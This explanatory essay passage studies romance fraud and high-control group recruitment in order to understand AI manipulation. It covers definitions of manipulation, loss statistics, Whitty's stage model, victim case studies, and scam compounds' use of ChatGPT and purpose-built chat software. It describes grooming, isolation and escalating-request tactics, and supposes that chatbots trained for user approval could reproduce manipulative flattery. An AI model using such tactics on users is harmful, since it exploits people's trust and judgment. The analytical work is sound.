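# What Romance Fraud and Cult Recruitment Reveal About AI Manipulation

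## What counts as manipulation, and why study fraud and recruitment

Romance fraud means getting money from someone by feigning a romantic relationship. Usually a stranger makes contact online, writes every day for weeks, and only then brings up money. Some religious and political groups recruit in a way that looks similar from the outside. Members give a newcomer a great deal of warmth and company, and months later the newcomer has new friends and has stopped calling home. In both cases, strangers can lead people to give up their savings or leave their families mostly by talking to them, which raises the question of which parts of that process a chatbot can carry out.

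Fraudsters already use AI in romance scams. The AI developer Anthropic identified one operation that ran more than 4,700 AI personas on fake dating apps, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. The people behind that operation used AI to deceive on purpose. A separate worry is that ordinary chatbots might pick up some of the same manipulative habits while being trained to please users, even though their makers didn't intend it.

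Fraud and recruitment help with both worries because researchers have followed them over the right length of time, interviewing victims, living alongside recruiters and counting how many newcomers stayed. Most experiments on AI persuasion are far shorter. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that a fraudster wants something, whereas a chatbot may not want anything. A definition of manipulation that assumes a scheming manipulator would therefore decide whether chatbots manipulate people before anyone had studied what they do.

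### Four kinds of influence

A woman is deciding whether to put her savings into a fund that her new online boyfriend recommends. Persuasion is any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does, so nearly everything he might try counts as persuasion. If he sends her the fund's audited accounts and she checks them, he is using what *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) calls rational persuasion, which works only if the evidence holds up.

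In the same paper, manipulation is influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. For example, the boyfriend goes silent for two days whenever she hesitates, and she pays to end the silence. Deception is a type of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief; he might send her screenshots of profits that do not exist. Coercion differs from manipulation because it forcibly narrows a person's choices, as when he threatens to send intimate photographs of her to her employer unless she pays.

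Philosophers have not settled on a scheme this tidy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, starts from ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, peer pressure, nagging, emotional blackmail and charm. No definition it considers fits all ten comfortably.

Some accounts define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, that covers subliminal advertising as people imagine it but hardly anything real manipulators do, since someone being guilt-tripped is still thinking. A looser version defines manipulation as hidden influence, but a teenager nagging for a phone does it openly. Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or guilt that the person has no reason to feel. This describes Iago's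 deception of Othello well, but it describes nagging badly. Nagging fits if manipulation is instead a kind of pressure that stops short of coercion, though that definition leaves out Iago.

Noggle himself proposes that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a weak-willed choice against one's better judgment. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen has given up on a strict definition and treats manipulation as a cluster of features, with some cases having more of them than others.

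Charm is difficult to classify if manipulation means trickery. A romance fraudster's affection is fake, so it clearly counts. But a recruiter who showers a newcomer with attention, a practice known as love bombing, may mean every word, and then it is hard to say what the trick is. A chatbot's warmth is a stranger case still. One could argue that it is false because there is no feeling behind it, or that it is only a tone of voice, like a shop assistant's. A broad definition of manipulation, as persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning instead of engaging it, handles these cases best. It leaves some borderline cases unclear, but it focuses on how warmth affects the other person's judgment, which an observer has some hope of finding out.

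### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

If the woman sees through the boyfriend and keeps her money, Akbulut and colleagues would still say he has harmed her. They distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the attempt to undermine someone's reasoning, and every act of manipulation involves it. Outcome harm also requires that the attempt works and that the change it causes is bad for the person.

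The distinction affects what a law can forbid and what a developer can test. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This rule concerns outcomes, but a developer testing a model before release has none to examine yet and cannot ethically defraud volunteers to produce them, so the developer has to rely on the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore use two measures: propensity, meaning how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, meaning how far its influence changes what people believe or do. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, one did not consistently predict the other.

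Process harm seems to be a harm even when everything turns out well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away. Most people would forgive the friend but still think an honest way would have been better, had there been one. That regret is a sign that something was wrong with the method itself.

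Cohen is not convinced that manipulation is typically bad. People constantly use small manipulations to calm each other's insecurities and get past awkward moments, and social life would be worse without them. This is a fair point about small cases, and it is relevant to chatbots, whose replies are full of small courtesies. But it is somewhat weaker when the courtesies continue for weeks, come from one source and all push the user in the same direction.

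### What the AI terms mean

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of writing which piece of text is likely to come next, then uses this to produce text piece by piece. Developers train it further, partly on people's judgments of which replies are better, until it can hold a useful conversation. Whoever runs the product can also add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation that users do not normally see. It can give the model a name, a manner, or a goal that the user doesn't know about.

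An assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, built on a large language model. A companion app is a chatbot that a company sells as a friend or partner. The same language model can run an assistant, a companion app and a fraudster's fake girlfriend, with little difference between them except the system prompt.

### Does manipulation have to be deliberate?

Most definitions of manipulation require intention. Akbulut and colleagues write "deliberately", and several of the philosophers whom Noggle surveys write "intentional" or something close to it. Noggle's encyclopedia entry illustrates the reason with a packed subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other. One man uses the crush to knock a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Everyone in the car bumps someone, but only he has done anything wrong. Similarly, every chatbot reply has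 to have some tone, and any tone will sway the reader a little, so intention seems to be what separates manipulation from unavoidable influence.

However, the intent requirement gives odd results when applied strictly to AI. If a language model has no intentions, it cannot manipulate anybody, whatever it writes. A chatbot that told a user her sister was only jealous of her would not be manipulating her, even though a boyfriend who typed the same sentence to the same effect would be.

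If the definition of manipulation requires intention, that intention could belong to a person, such as the fraudster who wrote the system prompt or the executive who wanted users to stay online longer. This works well for fraud but fails when nobody wanted the tactic. The intention could also belong to the model, for example when a system prompt gives it a covert goal and it chooses the means. But whether that is a real intention or a figure of speech is still an open question, and a definition that depends on the answer is of little use until it is settled.

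In 2022, the philosopher Michael Klenk proposed a different test, based on carelessness. Under this test, a manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method used shows that person any reason to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. The manipulator doesn't have to intend to deceive. A salesman who uses a line because it sells, and has never wondered whether it gives anyone a reason to buy, would be manipulating customers by this test.

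This fits a trained chatbot rather well. Suppose a company trains its model to give replies that users rate highly or come back for. The training will favour evidence or flattery, whichever gets that response. The influence on users is then careless in Klenk's sense, even though nobody at the company set out to manipulate them.

One difficulty with Klenk's account is that carelessness seems to require someone who could have taken care, and Noggle observes that the account requires a certain mindset in the manipulator. If the model has no mindset, the careless party is the developer, who arguably ought to bear the responsibility anyway. The account may also be too broad. A man who wears a good suit to an interview has probably not asked himself whether the suit is evidence of anything, but few people would call him a manipulator.

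Anne Barnhill, who also works on the ethics of influence, suggests identifying the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. For AI, this means asking whether a tactic appeared and, separately, whether anyone wanted it to. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to manipulate others. Accidental reproduction occurs when a system shows a manipulative tactic that no developer or user asked for. A definition that requires human intention covers only misuse, while Klenk's covers both, provided that some person or thing counts as careless.

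### Why "cult" is a disputed word

"Cult" once meant a form of worship, and some sociologists used it as a neutral label for small new religions. In popular use it has become an accusation, especially since 1978, when more than 900 people died at the Peoples Temple settlement of Jonestown, in Guyana. Many scholars of religion now write "new religious movement" instead, because they think calling a group a "cult" prejudges what an investigator is supposed to find out. The word suggests that members never really chose to join, an idea usually accompanied by claims of brainwashing, which researchers also dispute. Some former members object that the neutral phrase makes an abusive group sound like any other church.

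A "high-control group" is one that regulates much of its members' time, relationships and information. Observers can check this, so the term avoids part of the dispute over the word "cult". Control is a matter of degree, and a strict monastery or an army training camp would score fairly high. That is acceptable if the aim is to study how control works without first deciding which groups deserve blame.

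### What romance fraud costs

The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 23,159 complaints of "confidence/romance" fraud for 2025. Losses totaled $929.3 million, up 38% from $672.0 million in 2024. KSL reported that Americans over 60 lost more than half a billion dollars of that.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, gives a larger figure. Its May alert (FTC, 2026) said romance-scam losses rose 22% in 2025 to "$1.48 million", which must be a typo for billion. The agency's data for the first nine months of that year show losses of more than $1.16 billion from 55,604 complaints, according to Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion*. Adding the FBI's total to the FTC's would double-count some losses, because the FBI's complaint centre supplies data to the FTC's database.

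The alert also gives a loss of $2,020 per person, presumably a median, since the nine-month figures average about $21,000 per complaint. If so, a typical victim loses about $2,000 and a few lose far more.

All of these are reported losses, and most victims never report. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), its testimony to Congress in March, cites research finding that only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private organisation that takes consumer complaints). People over 60 reported losing about $3 billion to all kinds of fraud in 2025, but the FTC estimates that they lost between roughly $13 billion and $119.5 billion, or about four to forty times as much, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). The range is so wide because the FTC does not know how much fraud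 goes unreported, "particularly when losses are high", as quoted in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026). None of these estimates is specific to romance fraud, so it would be rash to use them to scale up the romance total. Embarrassment probably keeps some victims quiet; the head of the FBI's Salt Lake City office told KSL that nobody should feel embarrassed.

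The way agencies sort complaints also hides some romance fraud. In romance-baiting, often called "pig butchering", the feigned partner steers the victim into a fake investment. Because the FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, it may well file such a case under investment fraud. Losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud alone came to $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI lists dating apps among the places where those scammers find their victims. Nobody knows how much of the $7.2 billion was lost in scams that began as a courtship. The romance category also includes some fraud that isn't romantic, namely grandparent scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble, but this error is smaller. The GAO, Congress's auditor, has recommended that agencies develop a government-wide estimate and a definition of scams. The FBI disagreed with both recommendations.

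The FBI links a little over $19 million of the 2025 romance fraud losses, about 2%, to AI. But the bureau labels complaints as AI-related based on what complainants mention, and victims who never learned that software wrote the love letters can't report it. The real share is probably higher, though nobody can say by how much.

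## Romance fraud as victims describe it

Complaint figures show how much money people lost, but not why they sent it. Whitty (2013), in *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, tried to find out by interviewing 20 people, usually for three to five hours and nearly always in person. They were aged 38 to 71, and all but one lived in Britain. Sixteen had lost between £300 and £240,000. The other four had lost no money but still felt like victims because they had believed in the relationship. The relationships had lasted from a couple of months to three years, and one was still going on at the time of the interview.

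She used these accounts to build a model of the fraud as a sequence of seven stages. Most victims skip at least one.

### From the dating profile to the first request

The first stage is the victim's own hope of meeting an ideal partner. One woman wanted a romance like those in Mills & Boon novels. This hope alone explains little, since most people who join a dating site presumably hope for something similar and never send a stranger money.

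In the second stage, the fraudster's profile offers such a partner. The fake men were often widowed army officers or businessmen raising a child. The fake women looked like models and were usually poor students or in low-paid jobs such as nursing. Both kinds of profile gave the victim someone to look after, because the rich widowers needed comfort and the women needed money.

Grooming, the third stage, means building trust and getting the victim to confide before making any harmful request. Whitty took the word from research on child sexual abuse. People who meet on dating sites normally see each other within a few weeks, partly to find out whether the profile was honest. A fraudster who claims to be working abroad has an excuse not to meet, so the couple write to each other instead. Judy (victims' names are pseudonyms) got an email every day and chatted online for two hours every night.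 She said that you can live with somebody and not talk to them that much. She worried about him when a message was late, was relieved when it came, and "felt completely addicted".

Victims also told the fraudster things they had never told anyone, including former partners. *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* (Whitty, 2015) drew on the same interviews, 200 posts from an online support group, and an interview with an investigator who specialised in these cases. Victims often found the confiding therapeutic. They noticed only in hindsight that they had revealed more than they had learned.

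The medium may be part of the explanation. The communication researcher Joseph Walther calls some online relationships "hyperpersonal" because they become more intimate than they would have been face to face. The writer chooses what to show, and the reader imagines the rest favorably. The victims can also keep the messages, and they reread them constantly.

The fourth stage, "the sting", is the first real request for money. Most of the fraudsters started small. A fraudster might first ask for perfume or a phone to see how the victim responds. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. People who have agreed to one request tend to agree to the next because they want to be consistent. Occasionally the fraudster sends a gift himself. Ann started sending money after she received an enormous box of flowers with chocolates and a teddy bear, which persuaded even a doubtful friend that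 the man was genuine.

Other fraudsters go straight to a crisis. Fiona had told one man that she wanted to live in France and how much money she had. He said he would like to marry her and put in the same amount. After about a month he sent a message begging for help, and over a single weekend she parted with more than £90,000. A crisis leaves victims little time to check the story. Another woman was given an hour and a half to find £2,500 for the "diplomatic seals" on some luggage. She ran to the bank for an overdraft and had the money in an hour.

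### What happens when the victim refuses

When a victim refuses, the fraudster loses some time but learns which story didn't work, and he can return to grooming and try again later. This loop may matter more than any single stage, because he needs to succeed only once, however many times the victim refuses.

The fraudster can also reduce the amount he asks for. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone asks for far too much and then for less, so that the second request looks modest. Fred's supposed girlfriend wanted about £2,000 for an air fare. He couldn't afford it, so she said she could find half, and he sent the other half. Salespeople use this technique deliberately, but Whitty thinks that for fraudsters the smaller request was more of a fallback when the first one failed.

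Some fraudsters threaten to leave. Pam's fraudster broke up with her, and she protested that he could not just switch her off. They made up, and she sent the money. But anger can backfire. When Mark began asking questions because the story was getting "a little bit too much", his fraudster sent aggressive emails accusing him of not caring, and Mark left without paying anything. Mark may have been less attached than Pam, or his fraudster may have been clumsier, but it is hard to tell from one case of each.

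In the fifth stage, the fraudster continues with new crises or small requests that can go on for years. The fraud stops when the victim runs out of money, works out what is happening or, most often, hears it from the police. In a few cases there was a sixth stage, in which the fraudster, having taken all the money, persuaded the victim to perform sexual acts in front of a webcam.

The seventh stage is revictimisation. Even after the police told them about the fraud, most victims went back, either to the same fraudster or to a new one. One man had been a victim more than 40 times. Some fraudsters admitted everything, then said they had really fallen in love along the way. Others posed as West African police who had caught the culprit and could return the money for a couple of thousand pounds.

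Another victim went looking for the man in the photographs, though she knew by then that he had not written to her. Frontline's *Scammers Stole His Image To Lure the Lovesick* (2026) is about a man whose pictures fraudsters have put on hundreds of fake profiles over more than eight years. People who fell for the profiles have come looking for him.

### Why victims keep paying

Victims who have already sent money have a reason to send more, because stopping would mean they had sent it for nothing. This happens in other frauds too, but victims of romance fraud mostly wanted the relationship rather than a profit, so they could not tell from the amount they had sent that they were losing.

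Whitty also compares romance fraud to gambling. A slot machine that shows three lemons and an orange has paid out nothing, but the player feels close to winning and carries on. Romance fraud is full of these near wins. The victim buys a plane ticket, the boyfriend says he has had a car accident on the way to the airport, and paying the hospital bill now seems like the last step before they meet. Pam dressed up and spent £50 getting to the airport. She expected a wounded officer to come off the plane in a wheelchair and go with her to a cocktail party, but nobody came.

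Victims can go on believing the fraudster even after serious harm. Some women flew to Ghana to sign for gold and cash that supposedly belonged to their boyfriends, and armed men locked them up for days. Most of them went home and kept paying.

### Victims who checked the facts

Some earlier writers on fraud argued, roughly, that victims were not thinking. They used a theory called the elaboration likelihood model, according to which people weigh a message carefully if it matters to them and they are able to. Otherwise they rely on surface cues, such as how attractive the sender is. These writers thought strong emotion made fraud victims rely on these cues.

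Whitty does not think this explains romance fraud, because her interviewees often did check. They asked for and received boarding passes and news from the country where the boyfriend said he was living. Helen had a document, apparently from the US government, stating that her boyfriend could take leave only if someone released a certain sum. She felt she was paying the government, not him.

Much of this evidence came from the fraudster, and a person can think hard while favoring one conclusion. Whitty's preferred explanation is cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs, which people may relieve by explaining one away. One victim wondered why an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam on a Nigerian airline, and even thought of the "Nigerian email scam". The fraudster replied that a Nigerian ambassador was involved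 in his work, and the doubt went away. Most victims also dismissed a warning from a friend or relative who told them outright that it was a fraud.

These accounts complicate the idea that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. The victims reasoned a good deal, but from false evidence, and accepting the truth would have meant losing someone they loved. Advice to think carefully would not have helped them much.

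Knowing about scams may not help much either. One man told Whitty that he had ended contact with a supposed partner after two weeks, when the person claimed to be on a business trip to Nigeria and to need money. Later in the interview, it became clear that he was also involved with a second fraudster, who claimed to live in Romania and had waited more than a year before asking for money. The man was sure that this relationship was real.

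Whitty concludes that the more skilful the grooming, the more likely the victim is to believe it. That seems right, but there was also no mention in the Romanian story of Nigeria, which is probably the best-known warning sign in online fraud. The man may have known about Nigerian scams but not about scams in general.

### Jean Booth and "Donnie"

Whitty's interviewees were mostly looking back on what they now knew was fraud. Linderman's (2026) *'I want to cry, I want to vomit'* draws on a better record, because the Associated Press, for which she reported the story, followed one victim for a year and reviewed more than 10,000 of the messages.

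Jean Booth was 43, newly divorced and just laid off from a government job when "Donnie" wrote to her on the dating site Match in January 2025. He was supposedly a paratrooper and a widower with a four-year-old daughter. Over 237 days they exchanged 10,449 messages, about 44 a day, and she sent him more than $90,000. They never met, and by August they had not spoken on the phone.

The profile and the constant messages fit the stage model well, but Donnie did not start with a small request. In February he told her that his daughter's nanny was threatening to abandon the child unless he paid. Booth recognised this at once and wrote to him that it was "classic, perfectly executed and part of me knew the whole time". After he spent two days berating her for doubting him, she apologised for her "trust issues" and sent $7,800.

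She also kept checking. Early on, a friend who worked in information security ran a background check and found almost nothing. This reassured her, because Donnie had said he was in special operations. In April she paid for a more thorough image search and found his photographs on the Facebook page of a stranger's wife. He told her someone was using his pictures. She drove to an address he had given her and met Elizabeth, who also believed she was his girlfriend. He told each woman the other was crazy.

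Then Elizabeth stopped replying because she had changed her number after an unrelated scam. Not knowing this, Booth began to wonder whether Elizabeth was really a victim. In May Booth joined a support group for romance scam victims, and afterwards she texted Donnie goodnight.

Donnie treated every doubt as a fault in her. When she asked for a photograph with a timestamp, he told her she was "spiraling". When her sisters and friends called him a scammer, he pointed out that they were the same people who had supported her unhappy marriage, and she started avoiding them. This looks a lot like domestic abuse. *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?* (Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 study in which Cassandra Cross and two co-authors looked for nine types of psychological abuse in the accounts of 21 romance fraud victims and found eight.

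Besides dissonance, Booth had a practical reason to go on believing. Donnie had asked her to move into his house, so she had not looked for anywhere else to live. Admitting the truth meant accepting that she would be homeless on 1 May.

She never broke it off. Donnie began to drift away once she had nothing left. She sent him the last $5,000 in August, when she knew "somewhere in the back of her mind" that he did not exist. Later another man who had messaged her admitted that he was a Nigerian posing as an Englishman. They became friends, and he promised never to ask for money. In October he asked for help buying shoes to sell at a market stall, and she sent him $400. He may really have wanted the shoes, but she had known from the start that he was a scammer, and that had not deterred her.

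### How well the model stands up

Whitty's model dominates this field, which makes the model hard to test. Lazarus and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed studies of online romance fraud from 2000 to 2021 and found 26 that met their criteria. Whitty was an author of nine. Apart from those done in Malaysia, every study of victims used data from rich Western countries, which must be partly because the reviewers considered only work in English. Only two studies dealt closely with offenders, both in Ghana.

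The reviewers also think the model is less original than it looks. West African scholars had been writing for years about the older advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays a series of charges to release a fortune that does not exist. Whitty mentions the fraud but not their work. If the reviewers are right, the invented crises and escalating fees were already familiar, and romance fraud mainly adds the grooming.

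*Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025), a later review, gives the general outline more support. It drew on 50 studies and compared ten models of the fraud. Most of the models include an approach, a period of building trust and then the taking of money, but the frauds seldom run in a fixed order. The review also describes fraudsters going back to grooming when a victim resists. None of the ten models used information directly from offenders, and the review is not an independent check because its material included Whitty's own papers.

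The sixth stage has the weakest support, because some researchers have found no sexual blackmail. Whitty's two papers conflict on this even though they use the same interviewees. The 2013 paper describes fraudsters who threatened to send recordings to the victim's family and workplace, while the 2015 paper states that nobody reported blackmail. The later paper also describes a victim who lost about £70,000 in a weekend after a month's acquaintance. This sounds like Fiona, whose loss in the earlier paper was over £90,000. Neither discrepancy damages the main argument, but they are a reason not to rely on the details.

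Hindsight is a bigger problem. Once people know they were defrauded, they see every kind message as part of a plan, and they can come to see a string of improvised excuses as a "carefully orchestrated" series of stages. Booth's messages with Donnie are valuable because the two wrote them during the fraud. They show the same mixture of affection, crisis and blame, but they cannot show how much of it he had planned.

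The interviews also include few failed frauds. Only four of the 20 people had paid nothing, and all four had been involved enough to feel like victims. Someone who deleted the first message would not be in the study, so it cannot show how often grooming works or whether the fraudsters who failed behaved differently from those who succeeded. An experiment might, but *Tainted Love*, a review of 53 papers by Bilz, Shepherd and Johnson, found that experimental and other empirical work was still limited.

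Finally, the fraud itself has changed. *A scoping review of online romance scams* (2026), which covers 62 studies, distinguishes advance-fee frauds from investment frauds, known as romance-baiting. Most of Whitty's interviewees thought they were helping someone they loved out of trouble. A person who believes a new partner is making her rich has less reason to feel she is giving anything away, so the later stages of the model may not describe her well.

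## How fraud operations divide the work and use AI

Victims of romance fraud can't say how many people were writing to them. In romance-baiting, it is often several people working in an office. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, mainly about the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, where crime syndicates house and guard their staff. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The study also includes interviews with five victims, found through a Chinese support group.

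These interviews provide first-hand information from offenders, which the models that Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan reviewed lacked. But the sample leans towards people who got out, because the researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and interviewed only those who were physically safe. These people are good sources on how the work was organised but probably worse ones on how often it succeeded, because most of them never handled the final stage of a fraud.

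### Three phases and a handover

The researchers divide the fraud into contact, trust-building and extraction, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the first phase, workers send huge numbers of opening messages, either from fake profiles or as texts that seem to have reached the wrong number. If someone answers, the worker spends the first few conversations learning their age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decides whether to continue. Workers ask promising targets to move to an encrypted messaging app, supposedly for privacy, which also takes the conversation away from the dating site's moderators.

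Workers spend weeks or months building trust. They write every day, share the target's interests and tell an invented life story, usually about someone attractive and self-made. They slowly bring up investing as something the persona is good at and could teach. Workers follow playbooks for keeping a persona consistent and handling objections, so they need little social skill of their own. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, a job her managers had chosen because most men wouldn't ask much about it. On the rare video calls, someone stands in for the persona or uses face-swapping software.

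Once the target trusts the persona, the worker has to hand the conversation to senior staff. They bring the victim onto a fake investment platform, where the balance soon grows. Often they let the victim withdraw a small sum, so the platform seems to work when a cautious person tests it. Then they press for larger and more urgent deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the platform shows an error or a frozen account, and the victim has to pay a fee. This continues until the victim runs out of money or gives up.

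The insiders explained that the last phase is short, and a clumsy operator could waste weeks of work. The victim's affective bond, the emotional tie to the supposed partner, is with a persona, so a new typist can take over at the handover without the victim noticing. Presumably, software can take over the persona too.

Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar to see how many people each phase needs. They used floor plans that trafficked workers sketched and staffing figures that the division's HR personnel confirmed. About 87% of the staff, or some 260 people, worked on contact and trust-building. The remaining 40 or so handled extraction, management, money laundering and the technical systems.

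The paper's abstract describes this as 87% of scam labour doing tasks "readily susceptible to automation", which overstates the finding in two ways. The figure comes from one division, which may not be typical of an industry that the researchers think has more than 500 sites. Also, the 87% is the share of workers whose job is to hold conversations, which doesn't establish that a machine could hold all of those conversations equally well.

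The order of the phases is better supported. For *Victim as a Service* (2025), researchers had a chatbot pose as a victim and talk to real scammers. In one example, the scammer asked to change platforms five days after first contact, later mentioned an investment in passing, and finally tried to collect. Unlike interviews with victims, the transcript doesn't depend on memory or hindsight. OpenAI's investigators use a similar outline, "ping", "zing" and "sting", for cold contact, stirring up emotion and taking the money. They also apply it to fake jobs and fake fines, so the outline alone doesn't distinguish romance-baiting from other fraud, but the long middle phase does.

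### Which targets the workers drop

Building trust takes so much labour that operations try to avoid unsuitable targets. According to Gressel and colleagues, workers look for wealth, judging by a person's job, lifestyle or assets, and for signs that the person will be easy to manipulate, such as loneliness, quick replies and low scepticism. They drop people who have little money, rarely answer or keep raising doubts. Most of this screening happens during contact and early in trust-building.

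The Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He posed as Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean woman, and had four days to make each target fall in love. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in one month, or more than 1,600 a day. He recalled chatting with more than 100 people at once on a typical shift. At that pace, most of the 50,000 probably received little more than a few opening messages.

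This screening makes it hard to say how persuasive the method is. Suppose, for illustration, that an operation contacts 50,000 people, keeps 100 after screening and gets money from 20. It has succeeded with 20% of the people it worked on and 0.04% of those it contacted. The 20% figure is too high as an estimate for people in general, because the operation chose those 100 for their money and their trust. The 0.04% figure is too low, because nearly everyone it counts received only a message or two and no courtship. A better estimate would require workers to spend weeks on people picked at random, which syndicates have no reason to do.

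Screening also doesn't show who can be deceived. Jean Booth, who had just lost her job and soon doubted "Donnie", looks like someone a compound would have dropped, but he persisted and she kept paying. Compounds may drop doubters only because easier targets are available.

If AI made each conversation much cheaper, fraud operations would have less reason to drop anyone. They could keep working on the poorer or more sceptical people they now drop after a few messages. Gressel and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from their account of why operations screen people.

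### The workers are often victims too

Many of the people who write these messages did not choose the job. Recruiters promise legitimate work abroad, but on arrival the workers discover that they can't leave and that they owe money for their keep. One insider told Gressel and colleagues that the compound had billed workers even for "breathing seaside air". Managers threaten violence over missed quotas. Koorimannil, who told the Associated Press that "everyone is a robot there", remembered supervisors walking between the desks with electric batons.

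The syndicates' own paperwork supports these accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts that was probably working in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city. Its users wrote to targets, kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and made advertisements for "chatter" jobs that offered flights, meals and visas. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish the circumstances of any particular worker, and some people in the compounds work there voluntarily.

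A compound regulates its workers' time, movements and communications, so it would count as a high-control group. But it keeps them mainly by force and debt, which is more coercion than manipulation. The managers plan the theft of the target's savings, and a trafficked worker may send an affectionate message only to avoid a beating. The message is still as false and as effective as one from a willing fraudster, so the worker's coercion makes no difference to the target.

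Arresting the person at the keyboard may punish someone who was also a crime victim, while the people who designed the fraud hire a replacement. Some of the Poipet conversations touched on the risk that trafficked people could face criminal charges for what they had to do.

### What the workers used AI for

In late 2024, Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in their interviews. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Thirty said they had been told to access it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Managers feared surveillance by the Chinese government, so they told the insiders to avoid Chinese models.

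Workers routinely used the model to translate messages, so they could write to targets in Spanish or Arabic without knowing the language. They also routinely used it to change the tone of rough drafts, for instance to sound more upper-class, and to draft replies from chat history they pasted in. Fewer than 35% of the 34 described more automated uses, such as software that varied the opening messages or a single worker using AI to keep up several chats at once.

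No one reported an operation that had fully automated trust-building, let alone the whole fraud. The main obstacle was cost. Insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to the models. The same team's later texting experiment and other researchers' cost estimates provide context for that claim. All 34 people said that they used ChatGPT, but their answers don't show how much of the work it did or whether targets paid more as a result.

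Even a modest use of AI, such as translation, can change whom fraud operations recruit. A worker who couldn't speak the target's language used to be of little use, but with good translation almost anyone can do the job. Operators can now recruit people regardless of the languages they speak (Di Girolamo, 2026, *Deceptive by Design*). At least for a while, then, AI may widen the pool of people whom operators consider worth trafficking, even though it saves labour.

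Gressel and colleagues nevertheless think full automation is inevitable, because model prices are falling, rival syndicates will copy whoever profits first, and software is harder for police to raid than a building full of people. During the last year of their study, they saw automation spreading in the contact phase and early trust-building. They expect people to keep handling the extraction phase, because it requires improvisation and mistakes there are expensive.

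Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, told the Associated Press that human scammers may soon be unnecessary. But satellite images in the same investigation showed at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in the autumn of 2025. Syndicates that expected to do without workers soon would have little reason to build places to keep them. The syndicates may not have caught up with the technology, or they may expect to use both workers and AI.

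### Software made for the compounds

Pasting messages in and out of ChatGPT is slow, and by the time of the Associated Press investigation, some companies were selling software that did it for workers. The reporters interviewed 58 scam victims and three dozen current and former scammers. For the AI part of the investigation, they worked with C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates security issues and published Di Girolamo's analysis in February 2026.

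Di Girolamo examined two products that workers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. One, KT Smart Translation, let a worker write to several targets at once, in more than 100 languages, and recorded the chats so that Chinese-speaking overseers could read them. It also included a role-play chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which stored details a worker entered about a profession and suggested how a person in that job might answer. The worker with the beauty-industry persona had needed a job nobody would ask about, but a tool like this could help a worker posing as an engineer answer questions about the job.

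The other product, a suite called 007TG, managed targets much as a sales team manages customers. One of its tools gathered conversations from 15 platforms on a single screen and generated automatic replies. The makers also planned a record of whether another worker in the network had already talked to a target, and they advertised automatic transfers from one worker to the next. The tool also tracked changes in the emotional tone of targets' replies, which Di Girolamo thinks managers probably used to judge whether a worker was succeeding. A separate tool monitored the workers' computer screens and produced AI-generated reports on their behaviour.

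This evidence shows more about what the software offered than about what workers did with it. Di Girolamo relied largely on the companies' websites, a job advertisement for a programmer and the readable parts of the code. Companies that sell to fraudsters may exaggerate in their marketing, as other software companies do. It is also unclear how much the tools earned for their users. The AI Incident Database's *Pig-butchering scammers* cites wallet records linking 007TG to at least four scam networks that received $75 million or more, but those records don't show how much of the money came from using the software.

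007TG announced in December 2025 that it was closing, and blamed hackers. OpenAI banned three accounts after the Associated Press shared its findings. Such bans may have limited effect. According to Di Girolamo's analysis, the monitoring tool could connect to more than 20 models and model providers from the United States, France and China, so a customer who lost access to one could switch to another.

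### OpenAI's Cambodian cases

OpenAI's reports also describe this industry, using its records of what users typed. The first scam case OpenAI published, in early 2025, was a newly formed operation in Cambodia. People ran the fraud and used ChatGPT to help write their romance-baiting messages. They often made contact by replying to social media posts about golf from American men in their forties who worked in medicine.

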